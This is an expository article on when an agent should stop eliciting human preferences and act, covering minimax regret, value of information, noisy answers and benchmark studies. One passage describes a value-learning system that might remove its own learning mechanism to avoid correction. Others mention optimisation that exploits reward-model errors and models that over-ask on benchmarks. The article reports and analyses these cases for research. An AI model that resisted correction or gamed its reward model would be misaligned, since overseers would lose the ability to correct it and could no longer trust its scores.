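# When to Stop Learning Human Preferences and Start Optimising: Stopping Rules for Preference Elicitation

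## The decision to stop asking and start optimising

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, offering comparisons or watching choices. Researchers in decision analysis and artificial intelligence developed many of its methods for software that recommends things such as cars or investments. Any agent that acts for someone else faces the same problem. It begins unsure of the person's preferences, learns a little from each answer, and at some point has to act on what it has learned. A stopping rule is a condition under which the agent stops asking and acts on its current model of those preferences.

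An agent can rarely keep asking questions until it knows a person's preferences completely. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) call full elicitation "prohibitively expensive in most cases", in both time and mental effort. It would also be wasteful. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) point out that nobody needs to know exactly how a person feels about options that are unavailable or that another option already beats. Often a fraction of the information needed for the best decision is enough for one that is nearly as good. They conclude that the effort put into asking should depend on its effect on the decision. An agent that follows this advice will act while still unsure of what the person wants, so it needs a way to judge how much uncertainty is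 acceptable.

### What the agent knows

A person's true utility is what that person actually values, written as a function that gives every plan a number, with higher numbers for plans the person wants more. The agent never sees this function. It has a list of candidates, u₁, u₂ and so on, and gives each a probability, p₁, p₂ and so on. Its posterior is this set of probabilities after it has taken the answers so far into account. The expected utility of a plan x is then

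EU(x) = p₁u₁(x) + p₂u₂(x) + …

and an agent that had to act at once would, on the usual Bayesian view, choose the plan with the highest total.

That total is a proxy, a learned or written stand-in that the agent optimises in place of true utility. In systems that learn from human comparisons, the proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network trained to score preferred outputs above rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls the reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Only differences between scores affect the fit, so adding a thousand points to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

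Regret is how much less true utility the chosen plan gives than the best available plan. An agent doesn't know the true utility function, so it can only bound or estimate its regret. One approach that uses no probabilities is to keep every utility function that fits the answers and look for the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, which is called the minimax regret. In a task with many steps, the agent chooses a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. For a single decision, a plan and a policy are the same.

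### How an answer becomes evidence

People misread questions, get tired and slip, so an agent that took every answer as certain could easily rule out the truth. The usual remedy is to assume that a person picks the better of two options with a probability that rises with its advantage:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

In the Boltzmann model of choice, the chance that a person picks an option is exp(β × its utility) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options. The version for pairs is also called the Bradley–Terry model. The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, it runs from zero, where choice is random, to infinity, where the person always picks the best option. If two options are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being picked. With β set to 1, a utility advantage of 1 gives the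 better option a 73% chance, 2.2 gives 90%, and 5 gives more than 99%.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the Boltzmann curve by assuming only that a person settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin means a lower β. Other curves are possible. Marketing researchers often use random-utility models, in which the person maximises a utility that is randomly disturbed. The main attraction of the Boltzmann curve may be convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* credits it with a simple training objective and explicitly does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

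Given a choice model, the agent updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each candidate utility function by the probability that a person with those preferences would have given the observed answer, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If there are two candidates and the person answers correctly nine times in ten, each answer multiplies the odds on the candidate it favours by nine. Starting from even odds, one answer raises that candidate's probability to 90%, and a second that agrees raises it to almost 99%.

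The second step holds only if the two errors are independent, and often they are not. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a single fixed β amounts to assuming uniform random noise, while many human errors are systematic. Their example is the Linda problem. After reading a description of an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Asking the same people again would not average out the mistake. An agent that expected only random errors would grow steadily more certain of the wrong answer, and under a rule of stopping once certain, it would stop asking and keep that answer.

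### Three plans and one question

Much of the argument uses an invented example. An agent is choosing among three plans and considers two hypotheses about what the person wants. It gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.9 and hypothesis 2 a probability of 0.1.

| Plan | Worth if hypothesis 1 is true (0.9) | Worth if hypothesis 2 is true (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 6 | 6 | 6 |
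| Bold plan X | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Bold plan Y | −90 | 10 | −80 |

For example, an agent might manage an inherited house for an owner who probably wants to sell it but may want to keep it in the family for good. Plan X sells the house immediately, plan Y puts it in a permanent family trust, and the cautious plan rents it out for a year.

The agent is 90% sure that X is the best plan, but the expected value of X is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = 0. If hypothesis 2 is true, choosing X gives a regret of 100, because X yields −90 and Y would have yielded 10. The cautious plan has a regret of 4 under either hypothesis.

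Before it acts, the agent can ask a question whose answer points to the true hypothesis 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. In the Boltzmann model, this means that β times the advantage of the better option is about 2.2 for that question.

The example makes the agent's task easier by assuming that one of its two hypotheses is true. The agent's model is misspecified when people's true preferences, or the way they actually answer questions, fall outside everything the agent considers possible. This would happen, for example, if the owner wanted the house pulled down.

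### Stopping the questions, the search or the deference

A stopping rule can end the agent's questions, its search for better plans, or its readiness to be corrected, and a reason to end one of these may not justify ending another.

Most work on elicitation is about which questions to ask rather than when to stop. A complete set of pairwise judgements on 15 options takes 105 comparisons. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes software that asks for the comparisons that bear most on the current favourite and stops when a loss of more than 5% is unlikely enough. In simulations that capped the number of additional comparisons, the rule avoided between 11% and 36% of them. In a recommender system, the person can decide when to stop. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if people answer without error, the best set of options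 to recommend is also the best set to ask about, at least when the system looks only one question ahead. The system can therefore keep showing good options until the person takes one. This requires the person to make the final choice, which people give up when they delegate a task.

A stopping rule can also limit the search for a good answer rather than the number of questions asked. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Raising N increases optimisation without adding information about what people want. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a criterion for when to stop sampling that can be computed from the reward scores alone. Quantilisers limit optimisation differently, by picking at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted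 distribution of actions.

Deference means letting a human approve, correct or halt the agent's plan. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) treats the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, which he calls corrigibility, as a separate requirement from learning values. His reason is that learning values does not by itself make an agent protect the process by which it learns. Suppose a system rates some bad outcome highly, and can predict that more training data would lower that rating and lead it to pursue something else. By its present ratings, that change is a loss. If the system is built simply to take the highest-rated action, and one available action removes the learning mechanism, it may well take that action.

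Jeon and colleagues show that a robot can treat being switched off as evidence that the person preferred a stopped robot to whatever the robot was about to do. A robot that is still unsure of the person's utility function learns much more from this than one that has already put nearly all its probability on a single function. An agent could therefore have good reason to stop asking questions while people still need to be able to switch it off.

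### Why stopping too soon can be expensive

When to stop asking depends partly on whether the plan can be undone. Economists met this problem in the 1970s while studying decisions such as whether to clear a forest. Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, introduced quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives a two-period example in which the value of farming the land is known but the value of the forest is uncertain. If the owner waits one period and the forest proves valuable, preserving it brings 320 in total, against 140 for clearing it then. If the forest proves less valuable, clearing brings 140 and preserving only 60. Waiting lets the owner choose the better option in either case, while clearing at the start rules out the 320.

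Waiting has this extra value only if the agent will learn something in the meantime, so uncertainty that no inquiry can reduce is no reason to delay. Delay can also do irreversible damage, and the OECD gives the example of postponing action on climate change while warming continues. In the three-plan example, though, X is dangerous mostly because it is permanent. If the agent could cancel the sale the next morning, the −90 would shrink to the inconvenience of some paperwork, and the agent would have much less reason to ask first.

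Stronger search also makes errors in the agent's estimates matter more, even when its information stays the same. The forum article *Optimizer's curse* quotes an illustration from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, unbiased error whose standard deviation is one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the figure is about 2. The more candidates an agent compares, the more error tends to inflate the winner's score. An analyst can correct for this by pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, but the quality of the correction depends on the accuracy of the prior and of the assumed error size. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly notes that a larger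 N in best-of-N sampling can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Strong optimisation means searching a large space of plans, including plans unlike any the person has judged, for the one that scores highest. Soares describes a genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not forbidden this because they had not considered it. Soares calls the general difficulty "unforeseen maximums", meaning that the highest-scoring solution may be one that nobody pictured when they wrote or taught the goal.

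Whether the agent has learned enough to stop asking therefore depends on what it will do next. A posterior that is good enough for choosing among three familiar plans may be far from good enough for searching a million unfamiliar ones.

### Why asking too long is expensive

Asking a person a question has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person overseeing several AI agents, with separate penalties for the interruption, the time spent answering, the agent's own search for the missing information, and every period in which a task stays unfinished. The agents also compete for the person's attention, so a question that one agent could have settled from old records may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. An agent with other work to do can avoid some of the delay by asking early and carrying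 on while it waits.

An agent that faces no penalty for asking questions will ask too many. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tested this by removing the penalty from the objective of an agent that learns users' preferences for web tasks. The agent asked 1.79 times as many questions, and its net utility, which subtracts a penalty for each question, fell.

Long questioning can also make answers less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI company's coding tool approve 97% of its requests for permission to run commands. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most of these prompts with an automated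 check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact rates may not carry over. The decline still matters for any rule that treats the reliability of answers as fixed, as the three-plan example does at 90%, because a tired person's fiftieth answer might be less reliable.

Present-day agents mostly err by asking too little. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for its user, distinguishes between details that an agent could infer from the user's history and details that only the user can supply. By default, even the best agents obtained only 44.3% of the details in the latter group. With an explicit phase for clarifying questions, the agents completed more tasks, but a larger share of their questions were unnecessary.

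## Stopping when the worst possible loss is small

An agent that knows only roughly what a person wants can often still work out the most it could lose by acting now. Under stopping rules based on minimax regret, the agent stops asking questions once that loss is tolerable.

### From answers to a bound on regret

The agent keeps a set U containing every utility function that fits the answers so far, and compares plans two at a time. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the most that the person could lose by it, whichever function in U is the true one:

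R(x, x′) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

The maximum regret of x is its pairwise regret against the alternative that makes it look worst:

MR(x) = max over x′ of R(x, x′)

The agent recommends the plan with the smallest maximum regret, and this smallest value is the minimax regret:

MMR = min over x of MR(x)

Boutilier and colleagues describe the calculation as a contest with an adversary. The agent picks a plan. The adversary then picks a utility function from U and a rival plan to make the agent's choice look as bad as possible. If the minimax regret is below a tolerance τ, the agent stops asking and carries out the recommended plan. Otherwise it asks a question, deletes from U every function inconsistent with the answer, and recalculates. Because the agent never adds functions to U, the minimax regret cannot rise.

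In the three-plan example, U has two members, one for each hypothesis. The maximum regret is 4 for the cautious plan and 100 for each bold plan, so the minimax regret is 4. With a tolerance of 5, the agent takes the cautious plan and rents out the house without asking the owner anything.

With a tolerance of 3, the agent has to ask, because its minimax regret is 4. But the owner's answers are right only 90% of the time, so no answer can rule out either hypothesis. The minimax regret stays at 4, and the agent keeps asking forever.

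The agent could get around this problem by treating the answer as certain. One answer would then rule out all but one hypothesis, the calculated regret would drop to zero, and the agent would carry out a bold plan. One time in ten, the answer would be wrong and the plan would lose 100, giving an average regret of 10. The cautious plan's average regret is 4, so the agent would do worse by asking and believing the answer than by not asking.

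The rule doesn't use probabilities, so critics often call it too cautious. If the probability of hypothesis 2 were 1% instead of 10%, plan X would have an expected value of 9 and the cautious plan 6, but the agent would still choose the cautious plan. Boutilier and colleagues reply that it is hard to find reasonable probabilities over the utility functions of a wide range of users, and much easier to get upper and lower bounds. They add that a good average result is little consolation to someone whose own decision turned out badly. They also report that some procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on how much more they could have saved by answering further questions.

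### Choosing questions that shrink the bound

The number of questions depends heavily on how the agent chooses them. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (2003), used a common question from decision analysis called a standard gamble. The agent asks whether the person would rather have some outcome for certain or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability, say, 0.7 and the worst outcome otherwise. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, choosing the certain outcome means its utility is above 0.7, and choosing the gamble means it is 0.7 or below.

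Wang and Boutilier found that picking the question with the best guaranteed improvement works very badly. A question's guaranteed improvement is the reduction in minimax regret after the less helpful of its two answers. Often every available question has one answer that leaves the minimax regret unchanged, so no question has a guaranteed improvement and the agent stops asking. Wang and Boutilier tested this rule on a simulated bidder in three simultaneous auctions, with 27 possible bidding plans. The agent stalled after at most five questions in every run, with an average minimax regret of 0.8.

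Their best method weights each answer's improvement by the chance of getting that answer. They proved that, as long as the minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected improvement. In the same auctions, the average minimax regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The method needs assumed probabilities for the answers, but the agent uses them only to choose questions, so its guarantee still holds if they are wrong, though it may ask more questions than necessary.

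Because the bidder was simulated, the researchers could also measure the true regret, which an agent never sees. It fell below 0.1 after only five questions. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 would have asked many more questions after its plan was good enough, because the bound has to hold for every utility function in the set, including unlikely ones.

Boutilier and colleagues applied the method to two much larger problems, one with about 48 million possible houses and the other with 62 billion possible rental cars. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that a person's utility is a sum of small parts, each depending on a few attributes, such as yard size and whether there is a pool. Their program also avoids checking every rival. It finds the best choice against a short list of rivals, looks for the rival that could beat this choice by the most, adds it to the list and repeats.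 On one car-rental problem, the list needed only 63 entries.

They compared several ways of choosing questions. Halving the widest remaining interval provably reduces the minimax regret to ε after about n × log(m/ε) questions, where n is the number of unknown quantities and m is the total initial uncertainty. This was slow in practice because it asked about combinations that no available car had. A much quicker method was to ask only about the features of the current recommendation and of the alternative that could beat it by the most.

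For rental cars, this reduced the average minimax regret from 18% of the best option's utility to under 2% after 80 questions, and to almost zero after 160. For houses, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120 questions. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 questions may be a lot for ordinary shopping, but think that number is reasonable when the stakes are high. The experiments also used simulated people who never gave a wrong answer.

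### When one action is best whatever the answer

With a tolerance of zero, the agent stops when a single plan is best under every utility function left in the set. It may still be unsure of a great deal, but nothing it could learn would change its choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this case into a test for language models. The test uses the set of acceptable actions for each preference the person might have. If an action is in every set, the model should take it, and otherwise it should ask.

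In one of their examples, four residents rank four apartments, and the rule is to choose the apartment whose lowest ranking by any resident is as high as possible. Apartment 1 wins, since nobody puts it below third. If the model has no data on whether the first resident prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1, there is no reason to ask, because apartment 1 is second or third on that resident's list and wins either way. If the missing comparison is instead between apartments 1 and 2, apartment 1 could be last on the list, in which case apartment 2 would win. The first resident then has to be asked, even though only one comparison is missing in both cases.

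The shared-action test is stricter than minimax regret with a positive tolerance. In the three-plan example, no plan is best under both hypotheses, so the test requires a question even though the cautious plan can lose at most 4.

The benchmark has 8,640 tasks in choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups, and the researchers compared four models on the same 4,320 of them. The tasks come in pairs that involve the same kind of difficulty, but in one task the model can already justify an action and in the other it must intervene. The difficulty may be a missing preference, an unspecified rule for combining people's preferences, or a set of requirements that may be impossible to meet. When no option meets the requirements, for instance because every apartment within the budget is too far from work, further questions about taste cannot help, and the model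 should propose the smallest permitted change to the requirements. Exact solvers determined the right decision for every task.

| Model | Correct decisions | Pairs with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% |

The pair scores matter because a model that asked whenever anything was missing would get one task in each pair right without understanding the difference between them. Asking unnecessarily was the usual error. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it already had enough to act, as did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551.

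This seems to conflict with the iPrefBench finding that phone agents ask too little. Those agents probably asked too little because they had to notice for themselves that something was missing. In the tasks of Li and colleagues, the gap is obvious, and the hard part is working out whether it matters.

Models may over-ask partly because they skip that work. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, the researchers specified the form of the answer and asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. GPT-6 Astra's pair score rose from 85.7% to 95.2%, and Claude 5 Sonnet's from 74.1% to 88.7%. Part of the gain came from the clearer instructions about form, but listing the best action under each preference is also most of what the shared-action test requires.

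### How one wrong answer breaks the bound

Deleting every utility function that disagrees with an answer is safe only if the answer is right. A single wrong answer removes the person's true utility function from the set, and no later answer can restore it. The minimax regret still keeps falling, because it depends only on the functions that remain. When it reaches the tolerance, the agent stops with a guarantee that doesn't cover the person's true utility function.

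Such slips are hard to avoid in a long series of questions. Someone who gets one answer in ten wrong, independently each time, has only a 12% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their methods never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. This makes the questioning efficient, but it also means that the agent gets no sign, such as a contradiction, that an answer was wrong.

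*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured how much wrong answers harm elicitation based on minimax regret. Simulated people chose among 1,000 options described by three to six criteria, and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Elicitation stopped after an average of 5 to 17 questions, depending on the number of criteria. It found the best option in 60% of runs with three criteria and 28% with six. These figures count choosing the second-best option as a failure, so they don't measure how much utility the people lost.

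The researchers' own rule compares several thousand candidate sets of preferences. For each one, the agent counts how many of the answers would have to be mistakes if that candidate were correct. It considers only the candidates within two mistakes of the lowest count, and stops when the same option is best under all of them. The rule never deletes a candidate, so one that drops out after a wrong answer can return as right answers accumulate. The agent asked 11 to 36 questions on average and found the best option in 97% to 100% of runs. The margin of two mistakes suits fairly careful people. In a test with four criteria, accuracy fell to 88% when a quarter of the answers were wrong, and Escamocher and colleagues note that an agent would need a wider margin for less reliable people.

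### Confidence sets

Counting mistakes treats every wrong answer alike, although people are more likely to make mistakes when two options are nearly equal. The Boltzmann model accounts for this, and an agent can use it to build a confidence set, which is a set of candidates that contains the true one with a stated probability. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called UserAlign that does this to pick the answer that suits a particular user from a pool that a language model wrote in advance.

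A separate program turns each answer y in the pool into a list of numbers φ(y), its features. The user's preferences are a list of weights θ of the same length, and the utility of an answer is the weighted sum θ·φ(y). After each comparison, UserAlign goes through four steps:

1. It finds the weights θ̂ that best explain the user's choices so far.
2. It keeps every set of weights that explains them almost as well. Misfit here means the negative logarithm of the probability that given weights assign to the observed choices, and a candidate stays if its misfit exceeds that of θ̂ by no more than an allowance β.
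3. It takes the answer y that is best under θ̂, and searches the pool and the confidence set for the rival y′ and the weights θ that give y the largest regret, B = θ·[φ(y′) − φ(y)].
4. If B is at most a tolerance ε, it stops and returns y. Otherwise it asks the user to choose between y and y′.

Pădurean and colleagues set β so that the true weights stay in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ was 0.05 in their experiments. If the true weights are in the set, the true regret of y cannot exceed B, and UserAlign stops only when B is at most ε. So with at least 95% probability, the chosen answer is within ε of the best in the pool. They also proved an upper limit on the number of questions, which grows a little faster than the square of the number of answers in the pool. Lowering ε can raise this limit sharply.

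In practice, this version rarely stopped on its own. On four tasks with pools of 20 texts or 40 images, it reached the experimenters' cap of 199 questions at every tolerance of 0.5 or below, on a scale where regret cannot exceed 3. The size of the allowance helps explain why. Three of the tasks used 64 features, for which the formula for β gives an allowance of about 662 at the start and more later. Each answer can add at most about 3 to a candidate's misfit, so 199 answers can add at most about 607, which is too little to rule out any candidate.

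Pădurean and colleagues therefore recommend a faster version, which also deletes all weights inconsistent with any answer, though the 95% guarantee does not cover it. With a tolerance of zero, this version stopped after an average of 19 to 21 questions on the three text tasks and 49 on the images. Its choices beat the language model's default answer in 95% to 100% of comparisons. Another language model, set to answer as consistently as possible, simulated the users.

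The faster version also stops asking questions when the user's answers conflict so badly that no weights fit them all, even though such conflict is a reason to ask more. The confidence set is then empty, and the algorithm replaces it with the single best estimate θ̂. The chosen answer is by definition the best one under θ̂, so B becomes zero and the system stops.

The researchers tested the faster version on 960 paid participants, half of whom saw a description of a person and chose on that person's behalf. Among participants who followed their own tastes, the meal chosen after ten comparisons beat the default 86% of the time, against 77% when the system picked its comparisons at random. For images, the figures after 20 comparisons were 82% and 79%, a difference well within the margin of error. The study supports the way UserAlign chooses questions, at least for meals, but it did not try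 the stopping test on real people because every participant answered a fixed number of questions.

### Missing features and missing options

Even with perfect answers, the bound covers only the utility functions that the agent can represent. Boutilier and colleagues assume the agent already knows which attributes matter and which interact, and they leave learning this to later work. In one experiment, Pădurean and colleagues described meals by two features, how spicy they are and how much of their protein comes from plants. A shrimp pasta and a chicken pasta can have the same values on both. Choosing one over the other then has zero regret under any weights, so an agent could stop with the shrimp for someone who is allergic to shellfish. More questions of the same kind would not reveal this misspecification.

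The bound also covers only the plans on the agent's list. UserAlign can guarantee an answer close to the best of its 20 texts, but all 20 may be poor. Adding a plan to the list can also undo the guarantee. Suppose that the agent in the three-plan example had a tolerance of 5, stopped asking, and then found a fourth plan, Z, worth −1,000 under hypothesis 1 and 200 under hypothesis 2. The maximum regret of the cautious plan jumps from 4 to 194, because plan Z would give the agent 200 under hypothesis 2. Plan Y now has the lowest maximum regret, 190, so it becomes the recommendation, although its expected value is still −80.

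Decision theorists have long objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option that the agent does not choose can change which of the others it prefers. An agent that searches for new plans would therefore have to recalculate its regret each time it found one, because the new plan could invalidate the bound that allowed it to stop asking questions, even though it had learned nothing new about the owner.

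## Stopping when the next question costs more than it is worth

An agent that stops when its minimax regret is low enough ignores what a question costs and how likely the answer is to help. In the three-plan example, the agent with a tolerance of 3 never stopped asking. An agent that works with probabilities can estimate how much an answer is likely to improve its decision and stop when no question is worth its cost.

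### The value of an answer

An answer helps the agent only if it might change the plan. A question's value of information is the expected value of the best plan after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected value of the best plan now:

VOI(q) = P(r₁) × B(r₁) + P(r₂) × B(r₂) + … − B

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the possible answers to question q, B(r) is the expected utility of the best plan after the agent hears r, and B is the expected utility of the best plan now. By the agent's own estimates, this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. An agent whose questions cost nothing would therefore never have to stop asking.

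Value of information comes from decision analysis, where Howard described it in 1966. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used it to choose questions about preferences. They treated a new person's utility function as a random draw from a population, so the agent could base its starting probabilities on the recorded utilities of similar people. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, states that a question is worth asking if its value of information exceeds its cost.

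In the three-plan example, the agent starts with the cautious plan, worth 6. The owner's answer will favour hypothesis 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In that case the probability of hypothesis 1 rises to 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%, and plan X becomes best, with an expected value of 8.78. Otherwise the two hypotheses become equally likely, and the cautious plan is still best at 6. The expected value after asking is 0.82 × 8.78 + 0.18 × 6 = 8.28, so the question is worth 2.28.

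Suppose each question costs 1. The agent asks the first question because its expected gain, 2.28, is more than 1. If the answer favours hypothesis 1, a second question would raise the expected value from 8.78 to 9.44, a gain of only 0.66. The gain is small because the second answer has only an 11% chance of contradicting the first and making the agent return to the cautious plan. Otherwise, the agent would choose X anyway. The agent therefore stops and sells the house, with a 1.2% chance that the result is −90.

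### Planning more than one question ahead

The same calculation goes wrong if the first answer is unfavourable. The hypotheses are now equally likely, and one more answer would raise the probability of one of them to 90%. A bold plan with a 90% chance of being right has an expected value of 0, so the agent would stay with the cautious plan whatever the answer. One more question is therefore worth nothing, so an agent that looks only one question ahead stops.

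Two more questions are together worth 2.28. The first is certain to bring one hypothesis back to 90%, where the next question is worth 2.28, as it was at the start. The two questions cost 2 in total, so asking both is better than stopping by 0.28. An agent that began with even odds and looked only one question ahead would never ask anything.

In a larger example from Boutilier, six possible outcomes form a ring. The person values two neighbouring outcomes at 0.9 to 1 each and the other four at no more than 0.1, but the system has no information about which two the person prefers. Six decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal chance, and a seventh leads to a safe outcome worth about 0.75. After any single question, the safe decision is still the best, so a system that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. Two or three well-chosen questions, at a cost of 0.02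 each, would usually identify the pair and lead to a decision worth about 0.95.

Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole series of questions as one problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a standard model for acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the person's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the system either asks a question, which has a cost and changes its probabilities, or makes a decision, which ends the process. Leaving out a discount for delay, the value of holding probabilities b is

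V(b) = max { B(b), max over q of [−c(q) + Σ P(r) × V(b after r)] }

where c(q) is the cost of question q and the sum runs over its possible answers. The system stops when B(b), the value of deciding now, is the larger of the two. Looking one question ahead amounts to putting B in place of V on the right-hand side, as if the next question had to be the last.

In the three-plan example with a question cost of 1, the optimal policy is to keep asking until one hypothesis reaches a probability of 98.8%, then carry out the matching bold plan. An agent that does this has an expected payoff of 7.34 after subtracting the cost of its questions, compared with 7.28 for an agent that looks only one question ahead. It is also slightly more likely to cause a disaster, because it always ends with a bold plan and so has a 1.2% chance of a payoff of −90. The agent that looks one question ahead has a 1% chance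 because it sometimes settles for the cautious plan.

This problem is easy to solve because only the difference between the numbers of answers on each side matters. Chajewska and colleagues call the full calculation intractable when there are many outcomes and many possible questions. Boutilier's approximation for a problem with four outcomes took more than three hours on a computer of the time, but the system did this work in advance and then needed only a few hundredths of a second to choose each question. Errors in the approximation sometimes made the system repeat questions or ask nonsensical ones.

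Planning a fixed number of questions ahead is simpler, but the number of question sequences to compare grows quickly. In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017), a negotiating agent chooses from 258 possible questions to ask its user. To plan two questions ahead, it would have to compare 66,564 ordered pairs, and to plan three ahead, about 17 million triples. The agent instead looks one question ahead and recalculates after each answer.

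Even that can be slow when a question asks the person to choose from a set of options. For a catalogue of 506 options, Viappiani and Boutilier took two weeks to find the most valuable set exactly, but a shortcut took 0.05 seconds. The shortcut starts with any set and finds what the system would recommend if the person chose each option in it. These recommendations become the new set, and the program repeats the step until the set stops changing. The final set may depend on the starting set.

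Chajewska and colleagues choose questions by looking one question ahead, but use a different test for stopping. Their system stops when it estimates that its expected loss is below a threshold. The expected loss is the average regret of its current recommendation over all the utility functions the person might have. It is also what the system would gain, on average, from learning the person's true utility function, so no series of questions can be worth more than that. If the expected loss is less than the cost of one question, an agent can stop without planning ahead.

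In the three-plan example, the expected loss is 4 at the start and 4 again after an unfavourable answer, so an agent with a threshold of 1 would keep asking and avoid the trap. After a favourable answer the expected loss is 1.22, which is still above the threshold, so the agent would ask again, although the full calculation shows that it should stop.

Chajewska and colleagues tried their system on decisions about prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. They used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. With the looser of two thresholds, the system asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. The average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worst was 0.28. The stricter threshold reduced the worst loss to 0.087 but raised the average number of questions to between 5.9 and 9.

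### Information that doesn't improve the decision

To calculate the value of information, an agent has to work out its best plan after every possible answer. Many systems use a simpler measure, information gain, which is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty about the person's preferences. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. With two hypotheses, entropy is 1 bit when they are equally likely, 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one of them is certain.

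The two measures can rank the same question very differently:

| Position in the three-plan example | Probability of hypothesis 1 | Value of one question | Information gain of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 2.28 | 0.21 bits |
| After a favourable answer | 98.8% | 0.66 | 0.03 bits |
| After an unfavourable answer | 50% | 0 | 0.53 bits |

The agent learns most about the owner from another question when that one answer can't change the plan. Here the high information gain happens to be useful, because it would keep the agent asking where looking only one question ahead would make it stop too soon. But information gain doesn't depend on the stakes, so every figure in the last column would be the same if plan X were worth −9,000 under hypothesis 2 instead of −90.

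Baarslag and Kaisers show how a question can be informative but useless. In their example, an agent sells energy to a neighbour on behalf of its user, Alice. It can offer deal x, whose worth to Alice it knows, or deal y, which is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. It could ask Alice whether y is worth more than 0.75. Suppose the neighbour would accept either deal and x is worth 0.7. Without asking, the agent offers y, for an average of 0.75. If it asks, it offers y after a yes and x after a no, for an average of 0.7875, so the question is worth 0.0375. If x is worth only 0.6, the question is just as informative about y but is worth nothing, because even after a no, y would be worth 0.625 on average and the agent would still offer it.

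They compared this way of choosing questions with one that asks a fixed number of questions, each time picking the one whose answer is hardest to predict. In three standard negotiation problems, with simulated users who always answered truthfully, the agent that used the value of information did better at every question cost they tried.

Robots have the same difficulty when they learn how much weight a person puts on factors such as speed and safety. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) point out in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that different weights can lead to the same best behaviour. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. A robot that tries to pin down the weights may therefore ask many questions whose answers make no difference to how it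 drives.

### Stopping when a question teaches too little

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) presents a stopping rule for robots that show a person two movements and ask which is better. The robot looks for the question with the largest information gain minus cost. According to the paper's theorem, it should stop if and only if this difference is negative for every question.

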